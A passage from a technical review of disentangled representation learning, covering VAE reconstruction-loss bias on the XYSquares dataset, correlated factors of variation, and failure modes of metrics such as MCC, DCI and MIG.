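3. Ask for the values that each factor takes and reduce them to a short list.
4. Have the vision-language model choose one value from each list for every sample.

They tried this on VoxCeleb, a collection of videos of celebrities talking, and compared the answers with human labels for 100 samples.

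| Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 |
| Background | 0.92 |
| Hair colour | 0.84 |
| Hair style | 0.81 |
| Lighting | 0.72 |
| Shirt colour | 0.63 |

The list includes background and lighting, which CelebA's 40 questions omit. It also treats hair colour as one factor with several values, whereas CelebA has separate questions for black, blond, brown and gray hair. Barami and colleagues attribute the low figures for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which also affects human judgement. A newer model would probably do better on some of these factors, but no model can find the right answer to a question when people disagree about it.

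The vision-language model can also replace people in inspecting traversals. In one test, a program swaps some of the latent dimensions between two samples and decodes the result, and the vision-language model identifies each factor's value in the new video. If the program swapped only the dimensions for hair colour, hair colour should change and everything else should stay the same. The test doesn't require a full grid or hand-picked examples. Barami and colleagues consider visual examples useful for finding failures but too easy to cherry-pick to serve as the main evidence.

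To check the automatic evaluation, they ranked the benchmark's methods on two artificial datasets, once with the true labels and once with the vision-language model. The two rankings were almost identical. This is encouraging, but the benchmark has only six methods, and the simple cartoon characters and coloured solids in these datasets are much easier to describe than faces.

The same check isn't yet possible on real faces. When Barami and colleagues trained their best method on VoxCeleb, the reconstructed faces were blurry, and swapping the sex of two people also altered the background. They found similar limits in all existing methods, so there were no good models to rank. Even with better models, independent labels would still be necessary, because a vision-language model used both to choose the factors and to judge the results could make the same mistake in both. If it tended to label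 anyone with long hair as a woman, for example, it would also accept a latent dimension that mixed up hair length and sex.

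## XYSquares: a dataset built to make the usual methods fail

A dataset with perfect labels can still give a misleading picture of a method if the method succeeds only because of a convenient property of the images. In *Data Overlap*, Michlo, James and Klein (2022) argue that this is why VAEs do well on the standard datasets. A VAE places two images close together in its code when their pixels are similar. In dSprites and similar datasets, a small step in a labelled factor also changes few pixels, so the model recovers the labels through pixel similarity.

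XYSquares was built to test this. Its factors are simple, independent and correctly labelled, but it lacks the convenient property. The paper that introduced it appeared in revised form as *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2023).

### Why similar pictures get similar codes

A VAE adds noise to its codes. Because the penalty on the code keeps all the images within a limited range of values, the noise often moves one image's code into the region used for another, and the decoder then draws the wrong image. The resulting error is small if the two images are nearly identical and large if they differ in many pixels, so training can reduce the total error by giving similar images neighbouring codes.

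*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* had already described this effect and illustrated it with images of a blurred dot that varied only in position. A β-VAE with β = 150 stored the position in two latent dimensions. An ordinary VAE, whose codes overlap less, spread it over four, and at some points a small change in the code made the dot jump.

Michlo and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty helps only by making such mistakes more frequent. What the model learns from them depends on which mistakes add little to the loss, and therefore on the images and the formula that compares them.

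### How many pixels a factor changes

Their measure of distance is the VAE's own reconstruction error, applied to two images from the dataset. With the usual squared error and $n$ pixel values per image, it is

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}(x_p-x'_p)^2$$

On dSprites, where every pixel is black or white, this is the share of pixels that differ. Michlo and colleagues averaged it over at least 50,000 pairs of images per factor, with each pair differing only in that factor.

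| Factor | Average distance | Pixels that differ, out of 4,096 | Error saved by learning the factor | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.058 | 238 | 0.028 | 5 |
| Vertical position | 0.057 | 233 | 0.028 | 5 |
| Scale | 0.025 | 102 | 0.010 | 2.58 |
| Shape | 0.022 | 90 | 0.007 | 1.58 |
| Orientation | 0.017 | 70 | 0.008 | 5.32 |

The fourth column shows why these distances should predict the order in which a VAE learns the factors. If the code contains everything about an image except its scale, the decoder minimizes its squared error by drawing the average of the images at all six sizes. The remaining error is half the average distance between two images whose scales are drawn independently, and learning the scale removes it. With limited capacity, the model reduces its error most by learning the positions first.

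Shape and orientation rank close together. Michlo and colleagues left out pairs with the same value, which raises the average for shape because a third of independently drawn pairs would have the same shape. With those pairs included, learning orientation reduces error slightly more than learning shape. But shape takes at most 1.58 bits to store and orientation up to 5.32, so learning shape still reduces error more per bit.

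The predicted order matches the results of an experiment in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. The researchers gave a simplified model the true dSprites factors, had it learn how much noise to add to each, and slowly raised the limit on the total information it could transmit. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only the position. Scale was visible at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and orientation at 23.8. These limits can exceed the 13.5 nats in the dSprites labels because they are upper bounds on the information transmitted. Do and Tran's factor-by-factor scores for a FactorVAE fall in the same order.

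Michlo and colleagues also found that random pairs of dSprites images differ more (0.075 on average) than pairs that differ in one factor. They take this as further evidence that the factors suit the reconstruction error. This evidence is weak because changing one factor nearly always alters fewer pixels than changing all of them. XYSquares passes the same test, with 0.031 for random pairs and 0.010 for one-factor pairs, yet VAEs fail on it. Their better evidence is that pixel distance tends to grow with the difference between two labels, and that a β-VAE trained on Cars3D reproduced the pattern of pixel distances in its codes.

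### Why the axes line up

Distances alone can't explain why the latent dimensions line up with the factors, because rotating a code mixes its dimensions without changing any distance between points. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this alignment to the way the encoder adds noise to each latent dimension separately, a shortcut researchers had adopted mainly to simplify the computation.

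A small example shows why it matters. Suppose a decoder turns two latent numbers, $x$ and $y$, into three pixels with values $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. If the noise in the two numbers has variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the expected squared error is

$$(4^2+3^2+5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2+1^2+1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2$$

The penalty on the code increases with precision, which in effect fixes the product of the two variances. If that product is 1, the error is lowest when $x$ gets little noise and $y$ gets a lot, at $2\sqrt{50\times 3}\approx 24.5$.

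Without noise, rotating the code by 45° and adjusting the decoder to undo the rotation leaves the model's pictures exactly the same. With noise, the rotation changes the weights from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. The best angle gives an error of 23.2. At that angle, the effects of the two latent dimensions on the image are orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero. This happens, for example, when the two dimensions change entirely separate pixels.

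Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this for non-linear decoders by treating the decoder as approximately linear around each image. The result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by orthogonal directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, consider the linear approximation too restrictive. They model the decoder around each image as a linear step followed by a non-linear one, and find that the linear step becomes orthogonal but the decoder as a whole generally doesn't.

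To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated across dimensions, so that the noise could rotate along with the code. On dSprites, it scored 0.12 on a variant of MIG, against 0.33 for the normal β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. All three had the same images and the same reconstruction error. The form of the noise therefore matters as well as having suitable images, and Michlo and colleagues go too far when they play down the design of the algorithm.

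### Three squares on a grid

An XYSquares image is 64 pixels wide and 64 high, with a red, a green and a blue square on a black background. Each square is 8 pixels wide and can occupy any cell of an 8×8 grid. The six factors are the horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares, and the dataset is a full grid of

$$8^6 = 262{,}144$$

images. The squares never rotate, so XYSquares avoids the ambiguous orientation labels of dSprites.

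A square that moves one cell no longer overlaps its old position. The move changes 128 of the image's 12,288 colour values, switching 64 off and 64 on, which gives a distance of 0.0104. Moving seven cells or moving diagonally gives the same distance. Each square has its own colour channel, so the changes add up, and the distance between two images is 0.0104 times the number of squares that moved.

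Pixel distance still shows which square moved, but not how far or in which direction. Shuffling the red square's 64 positions into any order would leave every distance unchanged. The distances therefore give no reason to prefer a left-to-right ordering of the positions over an arbitrary numbering of the cells.

Michlo and colleagues trained a β-VAE and an Ada-GVAE on XYSquares and on four standard datasets (dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB). The Ada-GVAE gets extra information because it trains on pairs of images that may share some factor values. It estimates which latent dimensions stayed the same and averages those dimensions across the pair. The researchers tried eight values of β and two code sizes for each model, and compared the best scores.

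MIG and DCI disentanglement scores were both far lower on XYSquares than on the standard datasets, even for the Ada-GVAE. In the β-VAE's latent traversals, changing one dimension either had no obvious effect or had one that didn't match a factor. Each setting had only one training run, which would be too few to rank similar models, but the drop in scores was large.

### Bringing back the overlap

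If the lack of overlap caused the failure, restoring overlap should help. Michlo and colleagues reduced the spacing between grid positions from 8 pixels down to 1, and kept the squares, the eight positions per axis and the number of images the same. The table gives the number of colour values that change when one square moves along one axis.

| Spacing | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
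| 8 pixels | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 7 pixels | 112 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 pixels | 32 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 1 pixel | 16 | 32 | 64 | 112 |

At a spacing of 1 pixel, the difference between two images is exactly proportional to the number of steps. Moving one step on both axes changes 30 values, almost as many as the two separate moves combined, so horizontal and vertical position can also be told apart.

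Over five runs per setting, both models' scores improved as the spacing shrank. Disentangling the factors was still difficult at 7 pixels. Neighbouring positions overlap slightly at that spacing, but the noise in the code rarely makes the model confuse those particular neighbours, so it has few opportunities to learn that they belong together.

A second experiment kept the original images and changed how the model compared them. The researchers added a term to the reconstruction error that compares blurred copies of the two images:

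$$L(x,\hat{x}) = L_{\text{rec}}(x,\hat{x}) + \alpha\,L_{\text{rec}}\big(\text{blur}(x),\text{blur}(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of a 63×63 window around it, separately for each colour. Blurred squares overlap a lot when they are close together, and a little even when they are on opposite sides of the picture. Averaging makes the values very small, so the researchers set $\alpha$ to $63^2 = 3{,}969$. They kept the ordinary term because the decoder still has to draw sharp squares.

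With the blurred comparison, both models scored much higher on MIG and DCI disentanglement on the original XYSquares, so the same kind of network could learn the factors from these images. But the blur worked because the researchers already knew that distance across the picture mattered. Michlo (2022), in *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data*, reports that a program can also learn suitable loss functions.

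### A faint pattern that spoils the scores

XYSquares looks nothing like the standard datasets, so one might suspect that some other peculiarity makes it hard. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, avoided this problem by making small changes to dSprites and Shapes3D themselves:

1. Train several β-VAEs on the original images and pick the ones with the highest and lowest MIG.
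2. Train another network to produce a faint pattern for each combination of factor values. It should make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. Add the patterns to all the images and train new models on the result.

The factors and their labels stay the same. No pixel changes by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise within the same limits. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

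| Model | dSprites | With pattern | With noise | Shapes3D | With pattern | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the pattern cut every VAE's score by more than half, while random noise did no harm. The dSprites results are less clear, because the drops are smaller relative to the variation between seeds and noise hurt FactorVAE more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides the weaker dSprites factors, such as orientation.

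Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) is the only method in the table that doesn't reconstruct images. It learns from the order of images in a sequence, and the pattern had no clear effect on it. SlowVAE also learns from sequences, but its score still fell, so it apparently relied more on the pixels than on the timing. Stronger penalties restored some of the VAEs' scores, but mainly once the models began to drop factors altogether.

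### When equal steps make equal changes

The same dependence on pixels can help when the images are suitable. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) proved in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* that unlabelled images are enough to recover the factors under two main conditions.

The first is local isometry, which means that a small step of a given size in the factors always changes the image by the same amount, whichever factors the step involves. In symbols, $J^TJ = I$, where each column of $J$ is the change one factor makes to the image. The effects of different factors must therefore be orthogonal and equally large. The labels don't have to be evenly spaced, as long as some rescaling of each factor meets the condition.

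The second condition is that the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian. Two Gaussian factors form a round cloud with no preferred axes, but two uniform factors fill a square, whose corners show which way the axes run.

The method that comes with the proof finds the images most similar to each image and applies PCA to each of these small groups. It then combines these local descriptions into one map, which matches the true factors up to a linear mixture. Finally, independent component analysis (ICA) undoes the mixture by finding the least Gaussian directions.

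Horan and colleagues tested their method on 3,000 pictures of a white square at random positions on a black background, and it recovered the square's two coordinates. They also used a generative network to make eight sets of realistic images, each with two known factors, such as a cat's fur colour and pose. The average correlation between the recovered and true factors was 0.97 for their method and 0.39 for one of the autoencoders they compared it with. They had not tuned the autoencoders exhaustively, but the result suggests that suitable images alone don't guarantee success.

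These realistic images were favourable in two ways. First, the researchers took the factors from principal components of the generator's internal code, although the isometry condition concerns the images, not that code. Second, they sampled densely, with 3,000 images for two factors, or about 55 values along each axis. The same density for six factors would take about 28 billion images. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a connected range of factor values. XYSquares doesn't meet the second assumption because it has gaps between its positions.

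Even dense sampling wouldn't help with FactoShapes, where no rescaling of hue and scale makes all steps equal.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, drop the requirement of equal size. They prove that, under some further technical conditions, different factors need only have orthogonal effects on the image. The factors may even be correlated, as long as every combination of values can occur. They write that synthetic datasets can satisfy these assumptions directly, which helps explain why VAEs succeed on them.

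One of their examples shows that the right description of the data depends on which combinations of values can occur. The position of a ball on a field could be described by two distances along the sides, or by a distance and an angle from some point. In both descriptions, the two values have orthogonal effects on the ball's position. On a rectangular field, only the first description allows every combination of values, so it counts as the right one. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, the second would be the right one.

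### Is it a reasonable assumption?

Since the impossibility theorem rules out learning the factors of arbitrary images, every method has to assume something about its data. A defender of VAEs can say that XYSquares merely violates the assumption VAEs make, and that useful data may satisfy it. Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't account for real-world structure. Objects usually move smoothly instead of jumping by their own width, and a video of three sliding squares would include all the positions that XYSquares leaves out. The success of VAEs with 1-pixel spacing supports this reply.

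The defence is convincing for densely sampled images of a few objects, but less so for unrelated photographs, where two pictures with nearly the same factor values may still differ in most of their pixels. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the structure that VAEs exploit.

Even when a small change in a factor makes a small change in the pixels, pixel distance can be a poor guide to which factors matter. Michlo and colleagues measured this on SmallNORB, a dataset for recognising toys by their shape. Changing only the lighting gave an average distance of 0.053, almost the same as for two random images, while changing only the category gave 0.011 and changing only the camera's elevation gave 0.003. A VAE with limited capacity would therefore reduce its reconstruction error most by encoding the lighting. Gondal and colleagues suspected the same bias when their MPI3D reconstructions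 showed the wrong object.

Michlo and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to adapt how they compare images to the task, and they regard this as a form of supervision. The supervision can be mild, since choosing a blur requires knowing that objects move but not where they are in any picture. But without labels, a researcher can't check whether the chosen comparison matches the factors of interest, and a high score on dSprites doesn't show whether it does for other images.

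## Correlated factors and constructed representations: testing the metrics

The factors in a full grid are independent by design, but in real collections of images they rarely are, as with beards and make-up in CelebA. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have long feet, but anyone can imagine a tall person with small ones. A model trained on photographs of people might learn a single "size" dimension instead of separating the two factors.

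Träuble and colleagues prove that when factors are correlated, a VAE that mixes them can fit the data better than one that keeps them separate. When a VAE generates images, it draws its latent dimensions independently. If one dimension tracked height and another tracked foot length, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data. It can match the data exactly only by mixing the two factors. The impossibility theorem covers independent factors, for which it shows that some entangled models fit the images as well as a disentangled one.

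### Training on correlated pairs

To see how much this matters in practice, Träuble and colleagues made the factors of standard datasets correlated. They chose two factors, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and drew training images so that values $c_1$ and $c_2$ occurred together with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The experiments used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which for continuous factors would give correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. All other factors stayed independent.

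They did this for orientation and horizontal position in dSprites, the two arm joints in MPI3D, and three pairs in Shapes3D. On each version, they trained the six VAE methods from the 14,000-model comparison, using six settings per method and five seeds per setting. This produced 2,880 models, and later experiments with extra information brought the total to 4,260.

In models trained on Shapes3D data with a strong correlation between object size and viewing angle, two latent dimensions typically encoded both factors. One dimension followed the correlation, with size and angle rising together, and the other captured the remaining variation, with one factor rising as the other fell.

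To measure this mixing, the researchers kept only the entries in DCI's table of importances that were above a threshold. Two factors count as connected if the remaining entries link them through shared latent dimensions. The entanglement score for a pair is the highest threshold at which the two are still connected.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
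| Shapes3D, size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D, the two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The median for the other pairs was about 0.09 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on dSprites and 0.16 on MPI3D. The effect is large on Shapes3D but small on the other two. One likely reason is that VAEs separate orientation and the joints poorly even without a correlation, so the correlation had less separation to reduce.

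Even on Shapes3D, none of the standard scores showed a clear trend as the correlation grew stronger when they were computed over all factors, whether or not the test images were correlated. When the researchers scored only the two correlated factors, DCI disentanglement showed the mixing, but the other scores showed weak trends or none. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear trend in the overall scores partly to averaging, since only two of the six Shapes3D factors were correlated.

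The models had still learned something general. One of them could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data, and it placed them where a straight continuation of the existing pattern would put them. The two dimensions contained the right information along the wrong axes, so a few labels might be enough to straighten them out:

1. Label the two correlated factors in a small number of images.
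2. Use these labels to find the two latent dimensions that matter most for predicting the factors.
3. Fit a linear regression from those two dimensions to the two factors.
4. Replace the two dimensions with the regression's predictions.

With 100 labels, the repair reduced the entanglement score on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the next strongest. It fails if the mixture spreads over more than two dimensions or if a factor has no natural order. For the pairs that included colour, the researchers used a small neural network and 1,000 labels from uncorrelated images. This reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and angle. The repair also requires knowing which factors are correlated.

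Training on pairs of images that differ in only one factor worked better. The models often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score, so this supervision was apparently enough, even when the pairs followed the correlation. If size changed, for example, the new size still had to be likely for the viewing angle, so most changes were small.

Later methods try to avoid the problem by relaxing the independence requirement. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, however rare. Adding this requirement to existing methods improved disentanglement by over 60% in relative terms across many kinds of correlation. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) reports that methods that forced parts of the code to be independent during training on correlated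 data removed shared information, but predicted the factors less well on uncorrelated test images.

### What should a score do when factors are correlated?

Correlation also changes the scores. A dimension that tracks only one factor can still carry information about a correlated one, as with the beards in CelebA, and many scores count that as entanglement.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose two scores that avoid this. Minimality is the share of a dimension's information that concerns its best-matching factor, and sufficiency is the share of a factor's information that its best-matching dimension contains:

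$$\text{minimality} = \frac{I(z_j;y_i)}{I(z_j;x)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{I(y_i;z_j)}{I(y_i;x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y_i$ is a factor and $z_j$ is a latent dimension. The first score averages over dimensions and the second over factors. Minimality also falls when a dimension contains unlabeled information, such as the background. Do and Tran's JEMMIG similarly gets worse in this case.

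Suppose size and side now agree in 90% of the disc drawings from the first section, so small discs are usually on the left and large ones on the right. The "separate" code is again (size, side), and the "mixed" code is (size + side, size − side).

| Score | Separate, independent factors | Separate, correlated factors | Mixed, independent factors | Mixed, correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
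| MIG | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Minimality | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When the factors are correlated, MIG ranks the mixed code above the separate one. In the separate code, the size dimension also carries 0.53 bits about side, which narrows the gap that MIG measures. In the mixed code, the sum dimension carries 0.9 bits about each factor and the difference dimension only 0.1, so the gap is wider. The trained Shapes3D models had roughly this mixed layout, so a higher MIG on correlated images could have been a sign of more mixing.

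Minimality and sufficiency stay at 1 for the separate code, but they also rise for the mixed code. Almudévar and Ortega intend this, arguing that if two factors nearly always go together, a dimension that mixes them still describes mostly one thing. That is reasonable for someone who will only see images with the same correlation, but wrong for someone who wants to change one factor alone or use the model where the correlation no longer holds. Träuble and colleagues give those two uses as the main reasons for wanting disentanglement.

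Almudévar and Ortega also tested 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D while varying the correlations among the factors. Sufficiency predicted how accurately a classifier could identify a factor from one latent dimension, and its predictive power stayed stable while that of other metrics weakened. This is partly expected, because sufficiency already measures how much one dimension reveals about a factor.

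Another option is to control for the other factors statistically. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) introduces T-MEX, which tests whether a part of the code still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. A dimension that tracked only beards would pass, because it contains no information about whether someone is a man beyond what the beard label provides.

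### Metrics that miss their own definitions

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) used constructed codes, like the ones for the disc drawings, to check whether each metric gives high scores to representations that fit its own definition of disentanglement and low scores to those that don't.

One of their examples has three independent factors and three latent dimensions with these weights:

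| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dimension 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In one constructed representation, every dimension mixes all three factors almost equally, yet the FactorVAE metric gives it a perfect score. This happens because fixing each factor reduces the variance of a different dimension the most, which is all the metric requires. By contrast, DCI disentanglement gives only 0.60 to a code for 11 factors in which each dimension has 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other ten.

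MIG was the only one of the five metrics to pass both tests. But Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested it only for compactness, and their argument assumes that only one dimension contains much information about each factor. This assumption holds for a separate code when the factors are independent, but not when they are correlated, as the disc example shows.

### A resistor with two degrees of freedom

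Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, extend this approach to many more cases. They focus on the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, which appeared earlier in the DSReg and light-tunnel experiments. It works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation between every factor and every latent dimension, ignoring the sign.
2. Pair each factor with a different dimension so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
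3. Average the correlations of the chosen pairs.

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 62 papers on causal representation learning and the related field of nonlinear independent component analysis, and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 on $R^2$ and 2 on DCI. MCC remains common. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses it to judge whether a model has recovered individual factors. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports it with three measures of correlation, alongside $R^2$ and DCI.

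Their running example is an electrical circuit with a resistor. Sensors can measure four quantities: the temperature $T$, the resistance $R$, the current $I$ and the voltage $V$. Two laws connect them:

$$R = R_0\big(1+\alpha(T-T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and α measures how strongly resistance responds to temperature. Temperature and current determine resistance and voltage, so the circuit has four factors but only two degrees of freedom. A code that stores all four separately and one that stores only $T$ and $I$ are both correct, and which is more useful depends on the task. We can't expect a model that learns from sensor data to have Ohm's law built in, so it might reasonably learn either code.

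Joshi and colleagues tested the metrics by drawing random factor values and applying a formula to get the code, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. They used no images or training, so a wrong score could only come from the metric or from how a program estimates it.

#### Strong correlation

The first test gave the metrics a mixed code and made the factors increasingly correlated. MCC rose as high as 0.97, close to the score of a perfectly separated code. A small case shows why. Take two factors with correlation ρ, and let each latent dimension be one factor plus ε times the other, with ε between 0 and 1. Then

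$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. It is higher for correlated factors because a mixture of two nearly identical factors is nearly identical to either one.

As the factors become more correlated, MCC rises towards 1 for most mixtures but not all. If the code is the sum and the difference of the factors, the difference shrinks towards zero and its correlation with either factor goes to 0, so MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.50. Träuble and colleagues found roughly this layout in trained VAEs, so MCC may be less misleading for those models than the constructed codes suggest.

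DCI disentanglement dropped close to 0 even for moderately mixed codes, which makes it hard to tell them from useless ones. MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 for perfectly separated codes as the correlation between factors approached 1. $R^2$ was stable, but it doesn't distinguish separated codes from linear mixtures.

Joshi and colleagues require that a score not depend on the correlation between factors. When the score for mixed codes rises with correlation, they therefore count the rise as an error, while Almudévar and Ortega count it as a success. Joshi and colleagues' requirement is better for anyone hoping to control factors one at a time.

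#### Missing factors

The second test removed latent dimensions from a perfect code for ten factors. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one dimension was left, because it is averaged only over matched pairs, which left out the other nine factors. Factors are left out only when a code has fewer dimensions than there are factors. The usual dSprites model has ten dimensions for five factors, so a missing factor is paired with an irrelevant dimension and lowers the average. The invented representation from the earlier section, which stores scale and both positions but not shape or orientation, would score about 0.6 if it had two spare dimensions and 1 if it had none.

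Joshi and colleagues contradict themselves about DCI disentanglement. In their opening figure and a proof in the appendix, it stays at 1 when factors are missing, but in the figure for this experiment they describe a steady decline. Either result is possible, depending on the predictor. A penalised linear model can give every dimension zero importance for a factor it can't predict, which removes that factor from the score. Tree software that scales importances to add up to 1 can't set them all to zero. If the software spread a missing factor's importances evenly across the dimensions, DCI disentanglement would fall to about 0.86 with one factor missing and 0.35 with five missing.

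A representation loses no information when it drops a factor that the remaining ones determine. $R^2$ and DCI reflected this when the dropped factor was the cube of another, staying near 1 after its removal. No metric reflected it when the dropped factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance. For $R^2$, the predictor may be partly responsible, since a sufficiently flexible one could learn to multiply two inputs.

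#### Spare dimensions

In the third test, the code had more dimensions than there were factors. When every dimension was a different linear mixture of all the factors, DCI disentanglement should have stayed low, but it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to 0.80 with ten. MCC had the opposite flaw. When several dimensions together encoded one factor and nothing else, as the sine and cosine of an angle do, it fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to 0.65 with ten. DCI correctly stayed near 1 for these codes.

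Trained networks have shown similar disagreements. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) scored BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same image. Its code had 1,000 dimensions, while the VAEs it was up against had ten. On SmallNORB, with scores out of 100:

| Model | FactorVAE metric | DCI disentanglement | MIG | SAP |
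|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 81.0 | 51.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| β-TCVAE | 60.3 | 35.2 | 25.4 | 11.7 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 58.4 | 32.3 | 25.5 | 14.4 |

BYOL clearly scores best of the three on the first two metrics and worst on the other two, MIG and SAP. Extra dimensions make it more likely that the FactorVAE metric will find one that happens to vary little, while MIG and SAP scores fall when several dimensions encode the same factor. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used PCA to reduce BYOL's code to ten dimensions before computing MIG and SAP, and PCA can itself mix factors.

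On dSprites, an untrained network with 1,000 dimensions scored 61.4 on the FactorVAE metric and 19.8 on DCI, higher than a trained DIP-VAE-II, which scored 58.6 and 12.3. The study proposes a replacement metric, MED, which applies DCI's formula to mutual information instead of importances. MED gave the untrained network 3.8 and the trained DIP-VAE-II 14.7. It took less than 20 seconds to score a 1,000-dimensional code, while DCI took more than 14 hours.

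#### Pure noise

The last test used random codes unrelated to the factors. A metric should score these close to 0, but MCC was 0.83 when the code had half as many dimensions as there were samples. With so few samples per dimension, some random dimension will correlate with any given factor by chance, and MCC is computed from the best matches. DCI rose moderately, while $R^2$ stayed near 0 because the researchers tested its predictor on new samples.

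Joshi and colleagues estimate the MCC of noise as at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

for $m$ dimensions and $n$ samples. They conclude that MCC is unreliable when $m/n$ exceeds about 0.1. But their formula doesn't depend on that ratio. The values they list beside the 0.83 correspond to ten dimensions and only 20 samples, for which the formula gives 0.48. With 5,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives 0.04.

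A value of 0.83 looks too high even for 20 samples. The largest of ten chance correlations would average only about 0.44, unless the program computed them on a smaller part of the data. The general warning still holds for small samples. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions and 400 labelled examples, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.2. For ten dimensions and the usual 10,000 images, it would be about 0.02, so noise is not a serious concern in ordinary dSprites tests.

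### What carries over to dSprites

Joshi and colleagues leave out discrete factors. Shape in dSprites is one such factor, and its MCC depends on the arbitrary order in which the file numbers the square, ellipse and heart.

The study also leaves out codes with random noise, such as a VAE's full output, and doesn't test how often trained networks produce the patterns that the metrics score wrongly. Its constructed codes prove that a metric can fail, but not that any particular published score is wrong.

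### Checks before trusting a score

The papers recommend several checks, most of which cost little:

- Score a baseline. Joshi and colleagues suggest random or constant codes with the same numbers of dimensions and samples. An untrained network is a useful second baseline, because it also passes on some information about the image without having learned anything.
- Compare models with equal numbers of dimensions where possible. If the code has more dimensions than factors, use several metrics.
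- Find out whether the factors are correlated. If they are, score the correlated pair separately.
- Choose a metric for the property in question, such as modularity or compactness, as Sepliarskaia and colleagues advise.

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ over MCC and DCI, although $R^2$ doesn't measure whether a code separates the factors. When the labels come from a rendering program, it is better to train on the correlated images and compute the scores on a full grid of factor combinations.

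## User studies and generalization tests: are high-scoring representations interpretable?

Readers often take a high disentanglement score to support four separate claims:

1. The latent dimensions match the labelled factors.
2. A person can understand what each dimension does.
3. Changing one dimension has a predictable effect.
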